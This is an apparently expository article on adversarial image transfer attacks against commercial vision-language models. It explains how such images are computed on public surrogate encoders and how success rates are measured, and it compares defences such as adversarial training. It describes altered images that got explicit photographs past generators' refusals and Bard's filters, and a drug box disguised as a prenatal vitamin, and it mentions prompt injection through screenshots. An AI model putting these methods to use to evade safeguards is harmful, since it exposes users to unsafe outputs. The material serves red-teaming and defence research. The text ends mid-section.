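# Why some commercial AI model families resist adversarial images better than others, and what this shows about undisclosed safety training

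## How adversarial images are made on one model and tried on another

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a computer model misreads it, while a person sees little or no difference. For example, a model may describe a sailing boat when given an altered photograph that still looks like a dog to a person. Researchers first made such images in 2013, many of them for small programs that sorted handwritten digits. They now make them for commercial models that answer questions about pictures, including Claude from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google and Grok from xAI. Each of these names covers a model family, which consists of many versions that one company releases over time.

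Outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes. They therefore compute the adversarial image on a public model, called the surrogate model, and show it unchanged to the commercial one, called the tested model. This is called a transfer attack. The share of images that fool the tested model has differed widely between families, and developers publish too little about their training to show why. Some researchers suspect safety training, others suspect the way each model processes images, and faulty measurement may account for part of the difference. Judging between these explanations requires knowing what happens to a picture inside a commercial system and what the attacker computes.

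### The path of an image through a commercial system

An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch produces an image 1,075 pixels wide and 1,520 pixels high. A user can upload it in a chat window, or a program can send it through the developer interface. The system checks the image against size limits (8,000 pixels per side, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*) and may well then shrink it.

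Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* uses a picture of this size as its worked example. Claude divides every image into patches, which are squares of 28 by 28 pixels. Older versions of Claude accept at most 1,568 patches per image. The example would need 39 × 55 = 2,145, so the system shrinks it to 924 × 1,307 pixels and adds an empty strip at the bottom to make the height a multiple of 28. From Claude 4.7 onwards the limit is 4,784 patches, so the system keeps the same picture at full size.

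Other companies process images differently. According to OpenAI's guide to image inputs, GPT-6 Astra uses 32-pixel patches and by default does not resize a picture of this size, whereas the older GPT-4o shrank the shorter side to 768 pixels and counted the image in 512-pixel tiles. Google's *Media resolution* gives only the number of tokens, the units of input to the language part of a model. Gemini 3 and 4 use about 1,120 tokens per image by default and from 280 to 2,240 on other settings.

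| System | Size after resizing and padding | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Claude before 4.7 | 924 × 1,316 | 1,551 patches of 28 × 28 pixels |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 1,092 × 1,540 | 2,145 patches of 28 × 28 pixels |
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 1,075 × 1,520 | 1,632 patches of 32 × 32 pixels |
| GPT-4o, default setting | 768 × 1,085 | 6 tiles of 512 × 512 pixels |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default setting | not stated | about 1,120 tokens |

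Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, and an adversarial image differs from the original in small variations from one pixel to the next. Shrinking may therefore partly smooth away a change that an attacker designed for a particular image size and grid.

The patches next pass through the vision encoder, which turns the image into numbers that the language part of the model can use. Training makes the encoder give similar numbers to images with similar content, such as two photographs of sailing boats that have hardly a pixel in common. The language part writes its answer from these numbers and the words of the user's question. It doesn't receive the pixels, so the numbers are its only information about what the image shows. The companies' guides give exact resizing rules but don't describe the encoder's design or training data.

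Filters and rules of conduct can spoil a test. OpenAI's system blocks CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and Anthropic states that Claude refuses to name people in images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered portraits of celebrities so that models would mistake one for another. They had to exclude Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 because both declined to identify anyone. Counting those refusals as resistance would have given both models perfect scores, even though a refusal doesn't show whether the altered portrait fooled the model.

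### What the attacker computes

The attacker starts with an original image, which people should still see after the alteration, and a target image, whose content the attacker wants the tested model to report. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the most that any colour value of a pixel may change, on a scale of 0 to 255. With a budget of 8, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8 in most of their tests but 32 for pictures of medicine boxes with prominent lettering, which they found harder to disguise. Success rates measured under different budgets are not directly comparable.

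Write s for the original, t for the target image, x for the altered image and E for the set of surrogate encoders. In the standard form that Zhang and colleagues use, the attacker looks for the x that does the following:

maximise Σ cos( f(x), f(t) ), summed over every encoder f in E,

subject to |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

The adversarial image is the one within the budget whose encoding is closest to that of the target image, with closeness summed over all the surrogates. The formula does not involve the tested model.

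The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Real encoders produce hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a surrogate encodes the target image, a boat, as (3, 4) and the original, a dog, as (4, −3). Both arrows have length 5. Multiplying the matching numbers gives 12 and −12, which add up to 0, so the similarity is 0. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the dog picture until the surrogate encodes it as (4, 3). The products are then 12 and 12, and the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The surrogate now encodes the dog picture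 in almost the same way as the boat, though no colour value has changed by more than ε.

Because the surrogate's weights are public, the attacker can use calculus to work out whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the similarity. The program moves all the values a little in the favourable direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues used no more refined method than this long-established one because they wanted to know how much the simplest attacker could achieve.

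*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why changes too small to notice can move an encoding so far, and most textbooks would still begin with its explanation. Much of what a network does is multiply inputs by weights and add up the results. If an image has n colour values, the weights have average size m, and each value moves by ε in the direction that raises the sum, then the sum moves by ε × m × n. A larger picture has a larger n but the same budget ε. Even a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so tiny changes that all push the sum the same way can add up to a large one.

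Random noise has no such agreement, so it does far less damage. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which first reported the phenomenon, compared random noise with adversarial changes on handwritten digits. A classifier still got about half the digits right when noise had made them hardly readable, but it got none right after adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large.

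### Why an image made on one model can fool another

None of this yet explains transfer, in which a picture that an attacker has tuned to one network's weights can also fool a network with different weights.

Szegedy and colleagues tested that expectation. They split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and tried images made to fool one network on the others. The smallest changes that fooled the original network had little effect on a network trained on the other half, whose error rate was 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the changes, the error rate rose to 43%, while equally large noise still caused under 3%. A network with different layers, trained on the same half as the original, did worse, with an error rate of 98%. The blind spots therefore depended partly on the training data and the network's design,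 but the networks shared many of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a deep network and a much simpler linear classifier on adversarial images made against the deep network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, which would be unlikely if their mistakes came from independent quirks. The researchers concluded that networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, and that an adversarial change aligns with the weights they have in common.

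That account needed amending for larger models. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) examined five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For a given image, the directions in which the five networks were most sensitive were almost at right angles to one another, whereas networks with shared weights should have been sensitive in similar directions. But the boundaries at which the networks stopped recognising the object lay close together. This suggests that models can have similar category boundaries even when different changes to an image take them across those boundaries fastest.

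Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, shifted the explanation from the models to the data. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of label × f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an adversary makes the worst allowed change to each image. They proposed that many features are useful but not robust. These are faint patterns that do go with "dog" or "boat" in the training pictures, but that no human notices and a small change can reverse.

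In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a standard classifier put each one in some other class, then relabelled the images to match. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a fresh classifier trained on these images still classified unaltered test images accurately. The alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. If that is right, transfer is unsurprising, because two models that learn from similar data will probably pick up many of the same fragile patterns, and an image that manipulates those patterns will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial image works this way, and they cite a constructed case that does not.

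*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that the fragile patterns models share are useful only to models that learn in the same way. Networks that learn from labels, by matching related pictures, by filling in hidden parts of an image or by removing noise each pick up different fragile patterns, and adversarial images hardly transfer between them. The tests used very small pictures, so the result may not carry over to commercial models. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, a public encoder that learns by matching pictures with captions. If the result does carry over, a commercial encoder that learned in some other way might resist images made on CLIP even with no defence against them.

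*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes data on which two models are each vulnerable to small changes, but to different ones, so fooling both requires combining two changes. A model can therefore resist every image made on a given surrogate and still be as fragile as the surrogate.

There is no agreed explanation for why adversarial images made on one model also work on another. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, lists four candidates: similar features, similar weights, similar decision boundaries and overlapping regions of vulnerability. It notes that the similarity of weights seems to hold only for small datasets. For comparing commercial families, similar features and decision boundaries are probably enough, because images transfer to the extent that the tested model has learned to distinguish pictures in the same way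 as the surrogate, the model they were made on.

### Why attackers combine several surrogates

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. For each one, they trained a local surrogate on the hosted classifier's outputs and used it to make adversarial images. The hosted classifiers misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of these images, respectively. Attacks on today's large models usually use public encoders as surrogates, without training them to imitate the target.

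Those figures count any wrong answer as a success. Forcing a particular wrong answer is much harder, and images made on a single surrogate rarely do it. When Liu and colleagues made images on one ImageNet network and tried them on another, the second network misclassified at least 61% of them but gave the attacker's chosen answer at most 4% of the time. They then made images on four networks together and tried them on a fifth, which gave the chosen answer in 11% to 46% of cases, depending on which network they had held out. On Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose models they knew nothing about, the rate rose from 2% to 18%, by their own subjective judgement of the labels. Greater distortion probably doesn't explain the gain, because although the combined images were somewhat more distorted, extra distortion had not helped the single-surrogate images.

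Suppose one altered picture scores 0.99 on a first surrogate and 0.10 on a second, for a sum of 1.09, while another scores 0.96 and 0.71, for a sum of 1.67. Maximising the sum selects the second picture. Instead of changes that exploit a peculiarity of one encoder, summing favours changes that work on all of them, which are the ones with a chance on an encoder nobody can inspect.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, give another reason to mix surrogates with different patch sizes. Surrogates with small patches add fine detail to the alteration, and those with large patches preserve its overall structure, so a mixture covers more of what an unknown encoder might respond to. Commercial models do differ in patch size. Claude's current grid would cut the paper's 224-by-224-pixel test pictures into 64 patches, and GPT-6 Astra's would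 cut them into 49. Li and colleagues also found that, of the variants they compared, the one that brought the altered picture closest to the target image on the surrogates did worst on commercial models, presumably because it had fitted the surrogates too closely.

The choice of surrogates thus affects how robust a model appears. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) runs one attack with three surrogate sets and every other setting fixed, and the scores differ even on recent models.

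### Attacks on perception and attacks on conduct

The attacks described so far are misperception attacks, which change what the model takes an image to show but leave its rules of conduct intact. Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, so that its encoding matched that of a vitamin supplement for pregnant women. When asked whether the product was safe to take during pregnancy, most of the commercial models they tried said it was. That would have been the correct and helpful answer for the supplement, so the models were following their rules but had misidentified the product.

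An image jailbreak is an image meant to make a model do what its developer has trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a crime. Images that make a model misperceive what it is shown can produce similar results. Zhang and colleagues also altered explicit photographs so that their encodings matched those of dolls and teddy bears, and image generators that had refused to make cartoons of the originals mostly complied with the altered versions. The output broke the companies' policies, but the generators had mistaken the photographs for pictures of toys, which they would have been right to accept. Jailbreak images transfer between models much less reliably than misperception images, so results for one kind of attack do not carry over to the other.

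Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests or withstand manipulation, usually by teaching it to decline certain questions. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial inputs, with the correct answers attached, until it gets them right. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form on handwritten digits and cut the error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. A developer could do either kind of training without the other, and an outsider who suggests that a family resists adversarial images because of its "safety training" could mean either one.

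### How researchers count successes

The attack success rate is the share of adversarial images that produce the result the attacker wanted, and it depends heavily on how success is defined. For the celebrity portraits, Zhang and colleagues counted how often a model named the intended wrong person and how often it failed to name the right one. On the same 90 images, Grok 4.2 was fooled 54.4% of the time by the first measure and 95.6% by the second. The rate also depends on which images are included. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" that leaves out images that failed on the surrogate, which gives a higher figure than dividing by all the images made.

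Commercial models answer in sentences, so researchers also have to decide whether each answer counts as a successful attack. They often use a judge model, a language model that reads each answer and marks the attack as a success or a failure. Zhang and colleagues used one when testing whether models would call photographs of historical events fake. They asked each question five times because a model can give different answers to the same question. Li and colleagues supplemented a judge model with a count of matching keywords to rely less on subjective judgement.

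A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test has full access to its weights. Transfer attacks use white-box access to the surrogates and black-box access to the tested model. An adaptive attack, which the attacker designs against the particular model or defence under test, is a stricter test. A plain transfer attack isn't tailored in this way, so a low success rate may mean only that the surrogates were a poor match. Zhang and colleagues describe their own figures as lower bounds because a determined attacker could privately try several altered versions of a picture on the tested model and release the one that worked.

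## The gap between model families as first measured

In September 2023, Bard, the Google chatbot that preceded Gemini, had only recently begun to accept images. *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 100 adversarial images, along with Microsoft's Bing Chat and ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu. In October, the paper added GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that reads images, using the same 100 images. The comparison did not include Claude.

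### Four chatbots in 2023

Dong and colleagues used no target image. They wanted a chatbot to get the picture wrong in any way at all, so they moved its encoding as far as possible from that of the original. With the same symbols as in the standard attack, the attacker looks for the x that does the following:

maximise Σ ‖ f(x) − f(s) ‖², summed over every encoder f in E,

subject to |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ 16 for every colour value i.

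The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between matching numbers in the two encodings. If a surrogate encodes a dog as (4, −3) and the altered dog as (4, 3), the sum is 0² + 6² = 36. The sum is the same whether (4, 3) lies near a boat, a teapot or nothing recognisable.

The surrogates were the encoders of three public models: CLIP, BLIP-2 (which joins an encoder to a language model), and an image classifier. The researchers asked each chatbot to describe the image and counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong, not just the colour, number or background. Bard described a stone castle as two men, and GPT-4V described a snail as a face or figure.

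| Chatbot | Main object wrong | Image refused | Main object wrong, among images answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 23% |
| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 86% |

No chatbot was wrong about more than 4% of the unaltered pictures or refused more than 1% of them. Dong and colleagues concluded that Bard was the most robust of the four and ERNIE Bot the least.

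The middle of that ranking is less certain than the ends. Bing Chat refused 30 of the images because it noticed noise in them, whereas GPT-4V described such images vaguely, and Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4V's higher rate to this difference. Counting only the images each chatbot answered, the rates are 37% for Bing Chat and 45% for GPT-4V, and chance could easily produce that gap with so few images. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Bing Chat presumably used GPT-4V to recognise images. If so, the same model had a rate of 26% in one product and 45% in another, a month apart, and the difference may have come from what Microsoft had built around it.

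Bard had its own filters, which blocked pictures of faces and violent or pornographic pictures. Some of its refusals in the main test were false alarms by these filters. Dong and colleagues also attacked the filters, and got 36 of 100 toxic images past them. When they altered portraits with a budget of 16, Bard described 4% of those measuring 1,024 pixels a side and 8% of those measuring 250. With a budget of 32, the figures were 7% and 38%. Dong and colleagues took this as a sign that higher resolution makes an attack harder, though the two sizes of portrait came from different collections, which may differ in other ways.

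In a trial on 20 images, each surrogate alone produced at most one image that fooled Bard. Pairs of surrogates produced two or three, and all three together produced four. The researchers also tried adjusting the picture until public vision-language models would describe it with a chosen false sentence. This attack fooled Bard 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the attack on encodings. They suggested that commercial vision encoders resemble public ones more closely than commercial language models resemble public language models.

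### From whole images to regions

By 2025 researchers were mostly attempting the harder task of making a model report a chosen target image, and their attacks did well on public models but often failed on commercial ones. Li and colleagues examined these failures in a study released in March 2025 and presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The failed alterations looked like noise spread evenly over the picture, with no clear detail from the target image. Commercial models were either unaffected by them or reported something the attacker had not intended.

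Their own method, M-Attack, compares regions instead of whole pictures. At every step it cuts a random region out of the altered picture and another out of the target image, resizes them, and adjusts the pixels so that the two encodings move closer together:

maximise cos( f(region of x), f(region of t) ), averaged over the surrogates.

The next step uses different regions. If the target image shows a sailing boat, an attack on the whole picture can succeed on the surrogates with a faint pattern that works only when the encoder sees all of it. Cropping destroys most of that pattern, so the changes that survive repeated steps are those that make many separate parts of the picture resemble the boat or part of it, such as the sail.

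Li and colleagues found that the resulting changes were concentrated in the parts of the image that carry its meaning. The average change was also smaller than in earlier attacks, so heavier distortion does not explain M-Attack's higher scores.

### The scores of early 2025

The main test used 100 pairs of original and target images, a perturbation budget of 16 and three versions of CLIP as surrogates. A judge model scored how similar the tested model's description of the altered image was to a description of the target image. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. This rule is stricter than Dong's because a random mistake doesn't count, but a description that only partly matches the target can pass.

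They ran earlier attacks on the same models for comparison. One was SSA-CWA, which Dong and colleagues had used, now directed at a target image. It searches for changes that fool all the surrogates at once, and varies the picture while computing them to imitate a wider range of models.

The other comes from Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*. Most attacks compute each adversarial image separately, but AnyAttack uses 400 million images to train a network that produces the alterations. The network takes the encoding of a target image, 512 numbers from one version of CLIP, and returns a pattern of noise. Training adds this noise to an unrelated image and adjusts the network so that CLIP encodes the result like the target. The researchers then adapt the network to a particular task, using additional surrogate models to help the images transfer. They write in their abstract that the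 attack "seamlessly transfers" to Gemini, Claude, Copilot and GPT, but they give success rates only for Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and show examples for Claude and Copilot.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | 95% | 78% | 29% |

With M-Attack, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are 66 percentage points apart, which chance cannot explain. For a sample of 100 images, a measured rate of 29% is consistent with a true rate of about 21% to 39%, and a measured rate of 95% with a true rate of about 89% to 98%. The count of matching keywords put the three models in the same order.

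The success rates in the first row, nine, four and five in 100, are too close to rank the models, and on that row alone all three would have seemed robust. AnyAttack separates Claude from the other two, by 19 and 25 points, but it puts Gemini slightly above GPT-4o. An attack can show that one model resists it only if it succeeds fairly often on another.

The table also shows that the gap became large with the switch from AnyAttack to M-Attack. The switch added 53 points to the success rate on GPT-4o and 30 on Gemini 2.0, but only 6 on Claude 3.5, which is within the range of chance. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 images, M-Attack fooled Claude 3.5 19% of the time and AnyAttack 21%. An explanation of the gap must account for why Claude was already harder to fool with AnyAttack, and why the change that more than doubled the rate on GPT-4o brought no improvement on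 Claude. A general defence against altered images might produce this pattern, and so might an encoder that differs from CLIP in whatever respect M-Attack exploits.

Newer versions from the same two companies gave similar results. M-Attack scored 95% on GPT-4.5 and 37% on Claude 3.7. The score on Claude 3.7 was eight points higher than on Claude 3.5, but with only 100 images, that difference is too small to show that the newer version was weaker.

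*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports a stronger transfer attack than M-Attack, which had scored 37% on Claude 3.7. The paper traces part of M-Attack's weakness to its random regions. Two regions that share most of their pixels can require almost unrelated changes, so successive steps do little to reinforce one another. The improved attack averages over several regions at each step and uses a different set of surrogates. It scored 67% on Claude 3.7 in extended reasoning mode and 99% on GPT-4o. The gap between the two models fell from 58 points to 32, partly because the rate on GPT-4o had almost no room to rise.

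### What the researchers said about the cause

Li and colleagues report a success rate of over 90% on three OpenAI models in their paper's title, and their abstract lists Claude among the models to which the images transfer well. They did not set out to compare companies, and they discuss the low rates on Claude only briefly, as a limit of the attack.

The paper's only remarks on why Claude differs are in an appendix and concern the surrogates' patch sizes. The surrogate with the smallest patches contributed most to success on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, while one with larger patches, which better preserve the alteration's overall structure, contributed more on Claude 3.5. This may indicate which surrogates work well against Claude, but it doesn't explain what in Claude's design or training is responsible. The paper does not propose safety training as a cause, and none of its experiments test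 for it.

Dong and colleagues did consider defences that a developer might add deliberately. They called adversarial training arguably the most effective defence known, but doubted that it suited models of this size. It tends to make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures, it often takes ten times as long as normal training, and a model trained against one kind of change can remain vulnerable to another. They thought it more practical to clean images before the model processes them. They offered these points as recommendations to developers and did not claim that either method explained Bard's lead.

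The idea that safety training made Claude resistant therefore did not come from the studies that measured the gap. Later results also complicate it, because the order had reversed by autumn 2026. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* reports that the original M-Attack scored 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra.

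## The view that safety training explains the gap

Researchers who study text attacks have been quicker to credit a company's training. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 15.0% and 17.5% on two Claude models, against 70% to 90% on GPT and Gemini models, and describes this as a difference between providers in "alignment robustness". Such scores don't directly show how a model was trained, so the conclusion that training explains the gap has to be inferred from similarities between models in the same family.

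If a company's large and small models resist an attack about equally well while other companies' models don't, model size can't explain the resistance. It more likely comes from something the company's models share, and a company presumably gives all its models much the same safety training. The image attack M-Attack showed a similar pattern in early 2025. Its scores on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were much closer to each other than to its scores on Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7.

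The argument is weaker for images than for text, because Claude models also share ways of processing images that could explain their resistance. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 shrank images to the same size limit and divided them into patches the same way, and they may have had the same vision encoder. None of this could affect a text attack. Similar resistance within a family shows at most that the models share its cause. Attributing the resistance to safety training also requires evidence that some kind of training makes models resist altered images, and some reason to think the company used it.

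### How training could lower the success rate

The most direct method is to train the vision encoder on adversarial images. If this works, an attacker can alter a photograph of a dog to make the model see a boat, but the encoder will still pass the language model an encoding close to that of a dog.

A developer could instead train the model to report or refuse pictures that look odd. In Dong and colleagues' test, each of Bing Chat's refusals counted as a failed attack. A model trained this way would score well even if it misread the picture, because an answer that mentions strange texture and declines to guess doesn't match the target image.

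Companies also train models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions contained in the material a model is processing. An image can carry one, such as a line of text in a screenshot telling the model to forward the user's emails. This training could help with altered photographs only indirectly, perhaps by making the model more cautious about visual input in general. The altered photograph of a dog contains no instruction to ignore, and training the model how to behave can do little if the encoding already describes a boat.

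Of the three, only adversarial training of the encoder is supported by many experiments, so the strongest case for the safety-training view relies on it.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. In the notation used for the attacks, with w for the model's weights and y for the right answer to the original image s, the program does the following:

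minimise over w: Σ [ max over x of L(w, x, y) ], summed over every training image s,

subject to |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i.

L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. A common choice is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker, who looks for the altered image x, within the budget, on which the model does worst. The minimum outside represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even on that image.

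Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for an unaltered photograph. The loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, so ordinary training would change the weights very little. The program searches for the most damaging change to the picture within the allowed limit and finds one that lowers the probability to 0.1, which raises the loss to 2.30. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, which falls to 0.69 by the time the probability for the altered picture reaches 0.5. But the new weights have new weak points, so the program has to search again at every step, for every picture.

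The search uses the same step-by-step method as the attacks on surrogates. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) took ten steps per image, so each update of the weights needed about eleven passes through the network instead of one. That is close to Dong and colleagues' estimate of the extra computation. Ten steps only approximate the worst image, and a model that resists a short search can still be fooled by a longer one, so Schlarmann and colleagues tested their models with up to 10,000 steps.

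They also changed what the training aims at. An earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tuned CLIP to match altered pictures with the right one of ImageNet's class names. This distorted the encodings of things outside those classes, a problem that *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes as overfitting. It also used cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the arrows, although the language part of a model may depend on it. Schlarmann and colleagues' method, FARE, needs no class names. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, and trains a new encoder f as follows:

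minimise over w: Σ [ max over x of ‖ f(x) − f₀(s) ‖² ], with the same limit on x.

The part in brackets is almost exactly Dong and colleagues' attack on Bard. In the example of that attack, the dog's encoding moved from (4, −3) to (4, 3), a squared distance of 36. If training holds the worst case to (4, −2), the squared distance is only 1, and a language part trained to treat (4, −3) as a dog will probably treat (4, −2) as one too. A developer can therefore replace the encoder in a finished model without changing the rest.

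FARE took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. Dong and colleagues' objection that adversarial training requires too much computation is therefore much weaker now for a model with a separate encoder.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The other objection, that adversarial training makes a model worse at ordinary pictures, has held up better. Schlarmann and colleagues tested several encoders in LLaVA-1.5, a public model that joins CLIP to a language model, by asking it questions about pictures. The numbers after TeCoA and FARE are the perturbation budgets used in training. The attacker in the last column had full access to the model and a budget of 4.

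| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | General questions, unaltered pictures | Questions about text in unaltered pictures | General questions, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| FARE, 2 | 71.7% | 31.9% | 23.0% |
| FARE, 4 | 68.3% | 27.6% | 30.5% |
| TeCoA, 4 | 63.2% | 20.7% | 31.7% |

With FARE at a budget of 4, LLaVA scored six points lower on general questions and lost about a quarter of its ability to answer questions about text. It also became more likely to report objects that weren't there. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) attributes such losses to fine-tuning with a classification task that differs greatly from the encoder's original training. The loss on text questions would give a company whose customers upload invoices and contracts a strong reason not to use FARE.

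The loss is smaller when adversarial training starts earlier and is done on a larger scale. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with public ones trained adversarially from the start on pictures and captions from the web. With one of these public encoders, the same size as CLIP, LLaVA answered 51.9% of questions about unaltered pictures correctly, against 54.5% with ordinary CLIP. Under the strongest attack, with a budget of 8, it answered 25.9% correctly, compared with 14.2% with FARE and zero with ordinary CLIP.

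Malik and colleagues found that both the size of the training run and the captions mattered, and an encoder trained adversarially only to classify ImageNet pictures did worse than FARE on ordinary and attacked pictures alike. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) points out that adversarial training from scratch is computationally intensive, but the companies in question have more computing power than almost anyone. One of them could have made a model considerably more resistant while losing two or three points of ordinary accuracy, so outsiders can't rule out adversarial training merely because a model reads ordinary pictures well.

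### Open models with known training

Schlarmann and colleagues ran a transfer attack much like those on commercial models. They computed adversarial images on OpenFlamingo, a public model with the ordinary CLIP encoder, and showed them to LLaVA, which has the same encoder but a different language model. They scored LLaVA's captions by how closely they matched human-written ones. LLaVA with ordinary CLIP usually scores about 115, but it scored 25.5 on these images. With a FARE encoder trained at a budget of 2, it scored 115.9 on the same images, so the attack had no visible effect.

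The safety-training view depends on gaps like this, where the same pictures mislead one model but not another. However, the budget was only 4, a quarter of the one in the commercial comparisons. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test using Attack-Bard, a set of 200 pictures from Dong and colleagues' work with a budget of 16. Three versions of LLaVA reasoned in writing about what each picture contained, then had to pick the right label from a list of 30.

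| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | none | 82.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | encoder fine-tuned, budget 2 | 71.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | encoder and language part, budget 8 | 72.5% | 73.0% |

The alterations lowered ordinary LLaVA's score by 37.5 points and FARE-LLaVA's by 5.5. Delta2-LLaVA, whose developers used adversarial training for both the encoder and instruction tuning, lost nothing. With 200 pictures, the differences between ordinary LLaVA and the other two on altered pictures are much larger than chance would likely produce. The FARE result especially supports the safety-training view because a brief fine-tuning at a budget of 2 was enough to weaken the effect of transferred images with a budget eight times as large.

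Size alone did not give this protection. McDonald and colleagues also tested two much larger public models, which had to choose from 1,000 labels. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B's accuracy fell from 68.5% on unaltered pictures to 27.5% on altered ones, and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B's fell from 67.5% to 18.0%.

The surrogate models behind Attack-Bard included CLIP, and ordinary LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, so the attack was developed on a model closely related to the one tested. Adversarial training moves an encoder away from public CLIP, and some of its apparent benefit could come from that difference alone. White-box tests can check this for open models by attacking the defended model directly. Schlarmann and colleagues used them to try to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences on 25 pictures each, with a budget of 4. They succeeded every time against ordinary CLIP and never against FARE trained at the same budget,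 so FARE's protection did not come only from its difference from CLIP. However, Malik and colleagues found that such attacks again mostly succeeded against FARE when they doubled the budget to 8. Nobody outside the companies can run the corresponding test on Claude or GPT.

McDonald and colleagues extend the comparison to only one commercial system, OpenAI's o1 with image input. In other researchers' earlier work, Attack-Bard images had fooled o1 46% of the time, and 39% of the time when it reasoned for as long as the test allowed. McDonald and colleagues had their LLaVA models describe the same images and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose a label from each description. Using descriptions from the adversarially trained models, Claude was more accurate with little reasoning than o1 was with the most. Claude never saw the images, so the result doesn't measure its own resistance. The comparison is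 also rough because the prompts for o1 weren't public. Still, it suggests that extra reasoning can't make up for an encoder that has lost the relevant details.

A further experiment shows why. McDonald and colleagues applied FARE to the encoder of InternVL 3.5, a public reasoning model. Longer reasoning brought significant gains on altered pictures only after this change. On an altered photograph of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the adversarially trained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and led to a wrong answer.

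### Whether late training is enough

"Safety training" usually refers to a late stage of development, when a developer teaches a nearly finished model how to behave. Malik and colleagues tested adversarial training at that stage. They applied the min-max procedure to LLaVA as a whole, using the model's written answer in the search for the worst-case image. They updated the language model and the layer connecting it to the encoder.

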